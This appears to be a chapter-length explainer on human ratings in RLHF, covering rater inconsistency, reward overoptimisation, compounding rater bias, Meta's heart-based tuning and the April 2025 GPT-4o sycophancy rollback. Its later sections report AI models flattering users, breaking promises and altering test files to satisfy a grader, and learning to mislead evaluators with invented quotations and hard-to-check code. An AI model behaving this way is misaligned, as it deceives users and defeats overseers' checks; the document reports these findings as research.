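Asking people to repeat a judgement helps to separate mistakes from real preferences, because someone with a settled preference should choose the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent where they had called it "slightly better". The group was small, and because the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially, consistency on ordinary pairs may be lower.

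People would give the same answer twice in 68 per cent of cases if they had a settled preference and reported it correctly 80 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a reward model that predicted every settled preference correctly would then match only 80 per cent of people's choices. By that standard, the 72 per cent achieved by InstructGPT's reward models looks fairly good.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested consistency with more people on a different subject. In each of three to five sessions, 404 participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged. People departed from their own usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. At 20 per cent, two choices by the same person on the same case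 would match 68 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the chatbot answers. Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, for example by considering fewer facts about each patient, while others varied without a clear pattern.

People can even contradict themselves within a few minutes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from the PRISM dataset two years after their original ratings. Each talked to four models at once, then scored and ranked the conversations. Participants gave the same favourite in their scores and rankings only 69 per cent of the time. Indirect signals were a much poorer match, as the model that people chose to talk to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite in only about 30 to 39 per cent of cases.

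Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings don't express a preference. One PRISM participant said "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion. In another 14, the person seemed to form an opinion on the spot, with a different consideration coming to mind each time. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. However, PRISM participants judged answers side by side, so a greeting may also have scored better when the answers beside it were worse.

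Ratings also depend on how a request is worded. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. They conclude that inconsistency is not harmless noise. But a rater who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent, so this filtering may favour people who use the top of the scale over people who judge carefully. The researchers have not tested whether filtering produces a better reward model.

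### What a majority can fix

If raters make mistakes independently, a vote removes many of them. Suppose five raters are each right 70 per cent of the time. At least three of them are right 84 per cent of the time:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. The table compares the independent case with two where mistakes are not independent. In the middle column, a single rater is still right 70 per cent of the time, but one question in five misleads everybody. In the last column, the question misleads most people, so each rater has only a 40 per cent chance of being right.

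| Raters | Independent mistakes | One question in five misleads everybody | A question that misleads most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% | 25% |

Accuracy in the middle column never exceeds 80 per cent, however many raters there are. In the last column, each extra pair of raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

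Averaging scores works in a similar way. If one rater's reliability is r and raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average over n raters is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The readers of machine-written stories had a reliability of 0.08 individually and 0.33 as a group of seven. By this formula, it would take about 46 readers to reach 0.8. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) describes experts who rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four scales, one expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26, and the formula gives about 0.7 to 0.75 for the average of nine experts. The published estimates for the panel are higher, at 0.79 to 0.84, but not every expert rated every session. On a fifth scale, reliability was 0.03 for one expert and 0.30 for the panel. The simulated clients showed hardly any resistance or ambivalence, so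 the experts had little to judge on that scale.

### Pay, time and instructions

Pay for rating varies widely. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, and Keswani and colleagues paid $12. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) describes a test in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received one cent per comparison. To earn $12 an hour at that rate, a worker would have to read a question and two answers every three seconds. The instructions also asked workers to weigh helpfulness against length according to the "preference vector" (0.7071, 0.7071), which means giving the two equal weight. Three workers judged each item and the majority decided, but majority voting does little to make ratings reliable if none of the workers has time to read.

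Ghafouri and colleagues warn that time pressure encourages snap judgements, but speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In the kidney study, people who took longer were slightly less consistent, even after accounting for case difficulty.

Wang and colleagues' raters had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words and could look up facts online. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. Even so, the ratings differed depending on which company managed the raters. Those working through Scale AI often called one answer clearly better, while those working through Translated mostly chose "slightly better". The companies may have trained them differently, or Translated's questions, which were in languages other than English, may have been easier.

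Expertise helps with some tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares crowdworkers with other human coders on texts from 14 studies. Krippendorff's alpha between the two groups averaged only 0.20, while language models reached 0.33 with the same coders. But experts can disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health. Despite shared written criteria, reliability on the eight qualities they scored was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that the researchers cite as the usual minimum.

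### Raters who use AI

In September 2026, Cox reported for 404 Media that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor admitted using AI, saying they "needed a little boost". Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

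An internal document tells the people who check contractors' work not to use AI either, including Grammarly and machine translation. It also bans AI detection tools as unreliable. Checkers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell contractors which signs they noticed, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. One anonymous contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". That is a personal impression, and it excludes anyone who wasn't caught.

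The main danger of raters using AI is that their mistakes will be shared rather than independent. If five raters paste an answer into the same chatbot, they may all repeat its mistake, and their majority vote is no more reliable than the chatbot.

Another contractor, who had worked on several companies' models, told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A few such people would do limited damage. If 62 per cent of honest raters prefer one answer and a tenth of all raters always choose the opposite of what they believe, that answer's share of the choices falls to 59.6 per cent. The reward gap on the Bradley-Terry scale shrinks from 0.49 to 0.39, but the same answer still gets the higher reward.

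### Who rates, and what they can choose from

Users who rate an answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are not. If 1 per cent of the satisfied users and 5 per cent of the dissatisfied ones rate the answer, the developers receive 8 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. More than half of the feedback is negative, although only a fifth of users are dissatisfied. The proportions would be the same with a million users.

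Voting on Arena is also voluntary, so its data reflect who visits the site and who chooses to vote, as Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge. The PRISM sample covers many countries but leans towards white, Western and English-speaking participants.

Even a representative group of raters can only choose among the answers they are given. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, three of which the researchers had picked to express different values, such as religious tradition or an emphasis on reason and social change. People's choices varied widely within every country.

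The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and would welcome a mention of faith cannot show that preference by choosing among four secular answers. Asking a model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60 per cent. A language model classified the values in these answers, with 80 to 91 per cent accuracy on examples with known labels.

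### When raters want different things

Much of the disagreement between raters does not come from mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements that arose when raters compared two answers into ten types. They traced most of them to ambiguous requests or to the style of the answers. They also found that standard reward models fail to distinguish these cases from ones where raters agree.

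The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about attention-deficit disorder. On some qualities, their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If they had picked the better of two answers instead, a constant difference in strictness wouldn't matter, because it would affect both answers equally. But interviews suggested that they also had different ideas of good care. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. If two of them rate an answer 5 and 1, the average of 3 makes it look mediocre, although neither thinks it is.

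An ordinary reward model learns one score per answer, so it has to strike a compromise. Suppose 60 per cent of people want a short answer to the passport question and 40 per cent want a long one, with these rewards:

| Answer | People who want it short (60%) | People who want it long (40%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten weeks" | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| One paragraph | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A full page | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

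Training on the average rating favours the paragraph-length answer, which is nobody's first choice. If the model never wrote paragraphs, training would favour the answer "ten weeks", and 40 per cent of people would get the answer they like least.

### One reward model or many?

Modelling people separately could avoid this compromise. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimates of Arena users' tastes to predict how often people would prefer an answer chosen from ten models to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user. The chosen answer would win 54 per cent of the time if the choice was based on the question alone, and 65 per cent if it was also based on the user's tastes. In a simulation, 40 earlier choices by a user were enough to capture 58 per cent of this additional benefit. But the researchers calculated these gains from the same estimated tastes that guided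 the choice, without asking users to judge the chosen answers.

The advantage was much smaller when Kirk and colleagues tested personal tuning on real people. They tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on everyone's ratings together and another copy with an added component for each person. Participants saw one answer from each of four models, without knowing which model had written it.

| Model | How often people chose its first answer |
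|---|---|
| Tuned with a component for each person | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| No additional tuning | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, people scored the personal version only 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the pooled one. Most of the benefit came from tuning on ratings, whether personal or pooled. The model that received a description of the user did worst, largely because its answers were shorter.

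One obstacle is that each person provides so little data that it is hard to distinguish their tastes from mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants differ consistently in how much they reward length. But when the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from two halves of their conversations, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.02.

Giving a model personal details about someone does not guarantee a better answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred answers written with access to their personal details 39 per cent of the time and answers written without them 42 per cent. When the researchers told the models to use the details whenever possible, these figures changed to 35 and 49 per cent.

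Using a separate model for each person also risks treating their mistakes as preferences. When Fradkin and colleagues selected models for individual users, the chosen models had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower score may be acceptable when the user wants a friendlier tone or a clearer layout. But if someone marks "ten weeks" wrong because they remember the old figure, a reward model fitted to that person would favour "six weeks".

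## What happens when a system is tuned on ratings again and again?

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, went through five major updates in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved more training. Repeated rounds give developers several chances to fix a mistake, but if ratings favour something other than a good answer, each round also pushes the model towards it.

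### Goodhart's law

Suppose people rating answers about passports prefer the ones that link to the government's website, because those have usually been more accurate. If training rewards links, the chatbot learns to add one to every answer, including the wrong ones, and a link no longer indicates accuracy.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The British economist Charles Goodhart published the idea behind it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

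In training, Goodhart's law takes the form of overoptimisation, where the reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or begun to fall. To avoid this, DeepSeek limited its use of preference rewards when it trained R1.

The mildest cause is random error in the reward model. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it, and choosing the top scorers selects for both. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve,

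expected gain in quality = gain in reward × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Expected quality still rises with the reward, but more slowly.

Quality can fall when training moves the language model towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for such answers. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, the reward model may score a five-page answer about passports above a single paragraph, even though no rater ever saw a five-page answer. Scores can also be misleading when answers aren't extremely long. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model can then get higher scores by padding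 its answers.

A capable enough model might also manipulate its reward model on purpose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton simulated the rater. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the simulated rater's scores for its answers.

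They plotted quality against d, the distance between the tuned language model and the original. To calculate d, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its original one, average this over the new model's answers, and take the square root. Two formulas fitted the results:

quality gain with best-of-N selection = d × (α − β × d)

quality gain with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

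Here α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement fades. With best-of-N selection, quality peaks at a distance of α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula doesn't work close to zero.)

The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the first curve.

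| Drafts per question | Distance d | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Meanwhile, the score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, roughly in proportion to d, so developers who watched only that score would see progress in every row.

The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same distance for both.

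More surprisingly, the drift penalty, which keeps the language model close to its starting point, had the same effect on quality in these experiments as stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting point, the model's answers were no better with the penalty than without it. The researchers caution that this may depend on their training settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the simulated rater's scores as the truth, so their curves measure only the gap between a reward model and the rater it imitates. They point out that their experiments cannot detect a second gap, between what raters choose and what people actually want.

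### What later work changed

Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits such methods, with GPT-4's preferences used as the ground truth. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

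As a partial remedy, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and optimising against them cautiously, for example by counting only the lowest score any of them gives. An answer that exploits a quirk in one reward model then gets a low score unless the others share the quirk, which they probably do if they all learned from the same biased raters.

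The 2022 experiments also left open how the curve depends on the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

largest possible gain ≈ constant × √(log M or K, whichever is smaller)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the square of d, so K measures how far the developers let the model drift. Once K exceeds log M, more drift cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. The safe amount of drift therefore grows with the data, but very slowly. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(log M), raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by 40 per cent. Doubling the number to 600,000 would add less than 3 per cent.

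The researchers tested the rule with a simulated rater of 70 billion parameters. Across ten of their smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality and plain log M explained 99.0 per cent. That difference is too small to establish the exact formula, though the square root had a clearer advantage among larger reward models. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57.1 per cent. The pattern was similar when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the rater's choices. They have not yet tested the rule with human ratings.

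### How a small bias compounds

Even a reward model that predicts raters' choices perfectly can make a system's answers worse if the raters share a bias. The chatbot described earlier opens 30 per cent of its answers with a reassuring sentence, and 62 per cent of raters prefer answers that have one. The reward gap is 0.5, so a round of training at a pressure of 1 multiplies the odds of reassurance by exp(0.5), or 1.65. If the next round starts from the changed model and the raters' preferences stay the same, the odds rise by the same factor again.

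| Rounds completed | Answers with the reassuring sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

Four rounds at a pressure of 1 have the same effect as one round at a pressure of 4, because the pressures add up. The drift penalty doesn't prevent this if each round measures drift from the latest model, because it then penalizes only the small change made in that round.

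Comparing each version with the one before it doesn't reveal the problem either. If the versions differ only in how often they reassure, raters prefer the newer one between 51 and 52 per cent of the time in each of the first four rounds. Every version passes because the raters who approve the release have the same bias as those who supplied the training data.

If the raters eventually tire of the sentence and split evenly between answers with and without it, the reward gap is zero and the habit stays at 76 per cent. It would fall only if raters preferred answers without the sentence.

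Real raters' preferences won't be this constant, but experiments confirm that training passes on their biases. *BA-DPO* (2026) describes a test in which the starting model signed its texts with names from different groups equally often, so any imbalance after tuning had to come from the preference data. Ordinary direct preference optimisation picked up the bias in every setting and model tested. An adjusted method removed most of it by estimating the bias, either for all raters together or for each one, and correcting for it. But to use this method, developers have to know which feature to look for, such as length or formatting, and be able to measure it in every answer.

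### What fresh ratings correct

New ratings help when the reward model is out of date. Suppose a round of training leads the chatbot to write five-page answers about passports, and no rater has seen answers like these. In the next round, raters compare some of them with shorter answers and choose the shorter ones. A reward model trained on these new choices no longer scores the long answers higher. New ratings helped in a similar way in the nine-round study of extractive question answering, after its system had learned to abstain.

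Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the final quality rises by

β × d × log k

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round. Fresh ratings don't change the part of the curve that depends on α, so they reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the loss from random error.

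Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a small language model of 410 million parameters. In each round, a simulated rater compared answers that the latest model gave to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the model's true score collapsed to below zero after training moved it far from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every variant they tried.

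The results depended heavily on how the researchers carried information from one round to the next. Training the reward model on the ratings from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ratings or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little when the models were small, but combining larger ones worked almost as well as pooling the ratings.

Results also depended on where each round of training started. Restarting from the original language model each round was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest model instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result brought steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

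Restarting would also limit the compounding described above. If every round starts from the model that reassures 30 per cent of the time and applies a pressure of 1, the tuned model will reassure 41 per cent of the time, however many rounds there are. The pooled ratings still preserve what the developers have learned.

Wolf and colleagues could not test whether fresh ratings correct a rater's own bias, because their simulated rater was also their standard of truth. The compounding example suggests that they don't. Raters who like reassurance will rate it highly in each round, and a more accurate reward model will reproduce that preference more faithfully. Very frequent retraining also risks adjusting the system to chance variation in small batches of ratings, a form of what factory quality engineers call over-adjustment.

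### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold down a message to attach a heart to it, and they do this for about 0.1 per cent of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained the chatbot to get more hearts.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they seemed to reflect lasting satisfaction. New users who marked a 10 percentage point higher share of messages with a heart on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs up.

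They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts, so this tested the score only before it was used as a training target.

Next, the researchers tuned three copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters. All three received a reward for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. Both rewards came from reward models trained on the judgements of paid raters. The weight of the reward for hearts varied across the copies and was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one copy, and each copy received at least a million messages.

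| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts became 9.7 per cent more common with the lower weight and 28 per cent more common with the higher one. Hearts are so rare that even the larger increase is only 280 extra hearts per million answers. The reported error ranges are about 1 to 19 per cent for the first figure and 19 to 37 per cent for the second. The true ranges are probably wider, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one person can send many.

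The researchers estimated that helpfulness fell by 4 and 16 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because they come from a reward model, where only the differences between scores are meaningful. People were not asked to compare the versions, but on the Bradley-Terry scale a drop of 0.25 implies that raters would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56 per cent of the time, and a drop of 0.07 implies about 52 per cent.

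The clearest change was in tone. The tuned versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of their answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model therefore learned to favour farewells, and the chatbot began to say goodbye at the wrong moments. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

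The farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts. Answers containing "bye" became about 2 percentage points more common, and if each earned twice the usual number of hearts, the additional farewells would raise the total by only about 2 per cent. The warmer tone probably explains much of the rest, so the version with the highest weight did give users more of something they liked.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers decided it was useful only for improving tone and style. A warm message with the wrong passport waiting time could score as well as one with the right time. The model also gave lower scores to proper refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this penalty.

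A second round of tuning on new heart ratings would probably reduce the misplaced goodbyes, because few people would give a heart to a goodbye that answers their greeting. It would do little to improve accuracy, since users who don't know the right answer would keep rewarding friendly but wrong answers. The researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness, instead of adding the rewards together, but they have not tested this.

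### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

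According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those the company already used.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its "early assessment" in a longer account, published on 2 May, was that the changes may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreement, probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

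The account includes no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The explanation is plausible, since users voting on Arena also favour answers that agree with them, but another part of the update may have mattered more.

OpenAI's account of why it released the update is more reliable, because the company knows what its tests found and how it made the decision. The new version generally did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

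That trial could not have been an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more agreeable and users favour agreeable answers, the fault will look like an improvement in the trial results. The same problem occurs in the compounding example, where raters with the same bias approve every new version.

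Some of OpenAI's expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. They had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable figures and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI then announced that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its first statement had also included a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight than immediate reactions.

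Later evidence suggests that the risk of sycophancy did not end when OpenAI withdrew the update. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles increase inappropriate agreement, which fits OpenAI's concern about memory. The contractors in Cox's report were still checking ChatGPT's answers for sycophancy in 2026. Neither source measures whether newer versions of ChatGPT are more or less sycophantic than the withdrawn one.

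### Models that side with their grader

Training can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or an automatic check. A model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helpful answers. To tell them apart, researchers have to find cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

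Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created artificial cases in which the grader and users prefer different things. They trained two copies of a language model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, internal memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the original model was sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward.

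The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because models can recognise that as a test. In an earlier trial, one model sided with the users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed little when the other three conflicted with each other, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to instructions in general. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

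In a second experiment, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
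| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. In one example from the late version, the model wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, and then wrote about how it would be graded. It promised not to use the tool, and then used it. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

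Training that rewarded cheating made models more responsive to the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to pass programming tests by altering the test files. The grader's preference shifted its choice of programming style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. None of the invented documents mentioned altering test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

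An automatic program graded the code in these experiments, and the evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from a single run. The researchers chose programming because developers train models heavily on it and the tasks often contain clues about how they are graded. They suggest that a chatbot trained on human preferences may be most aware of what earns rewards in conversation, but they did not test this. If they are right, more rounds of ratings could teach such a model what raters check without making it more careful about what they miss.

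Newer models have shown signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work to match. Even when the model wrote nothing about grading and the prompt didn't mention it, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of the training episodes sampled. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

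## Which errors can ratings not correct?

Suppose a chatbot says that a passport takes six weeks and supports this with an invented quotation from the passport office. If the quotation is obviously fake, users mark the answer wrong, and training makes such answers rarer. If it looks genuine, users who don't check it mark the answer correct, and training makes such answers more common. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that people judge to be right. Training on ratings can raise this rate because it rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are.

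### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured false approval before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model against predicted ratings. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. One model answered questions about passages that averaged 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice.

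Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage as they did so. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The researchers got the right answers from people who had no time limit.

The researchers trained the model in two separate runs, one with a reward model built from 38,716 choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena and the other with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests for each program, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

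| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Mistaken judgements | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest tests of each program | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of right answers barely changed in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on judgements of similar arguments, evaluators did worse than chance. They did not know which version of the model they were judging, and they used their full three minutes for both. About three-quarters of the evaluators made more mistakes after each of the question-answering runs, so the effect was not limited to a few gullible people.

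Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to see through. One argument switched from defending one option to defending the other, and some of the invented quotations were irrelevant to the question. After training, each argument defended one option throughout, the invented evidence looked relevant, and the logical errors were subtler. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

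Something similar happened with the programs. The trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, and made fewer of the mistakes that the students looked for first. One of its programs passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the student's first test.

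Training therefore corrected the faults that people could see. Contradictions and irrelevant quotations became rarer, but wrong choices remained and were harder to catch without those warning signs. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, more answers were right and people's approval of wrong answers rose far less, so the problem came from the reward rather than the training method.

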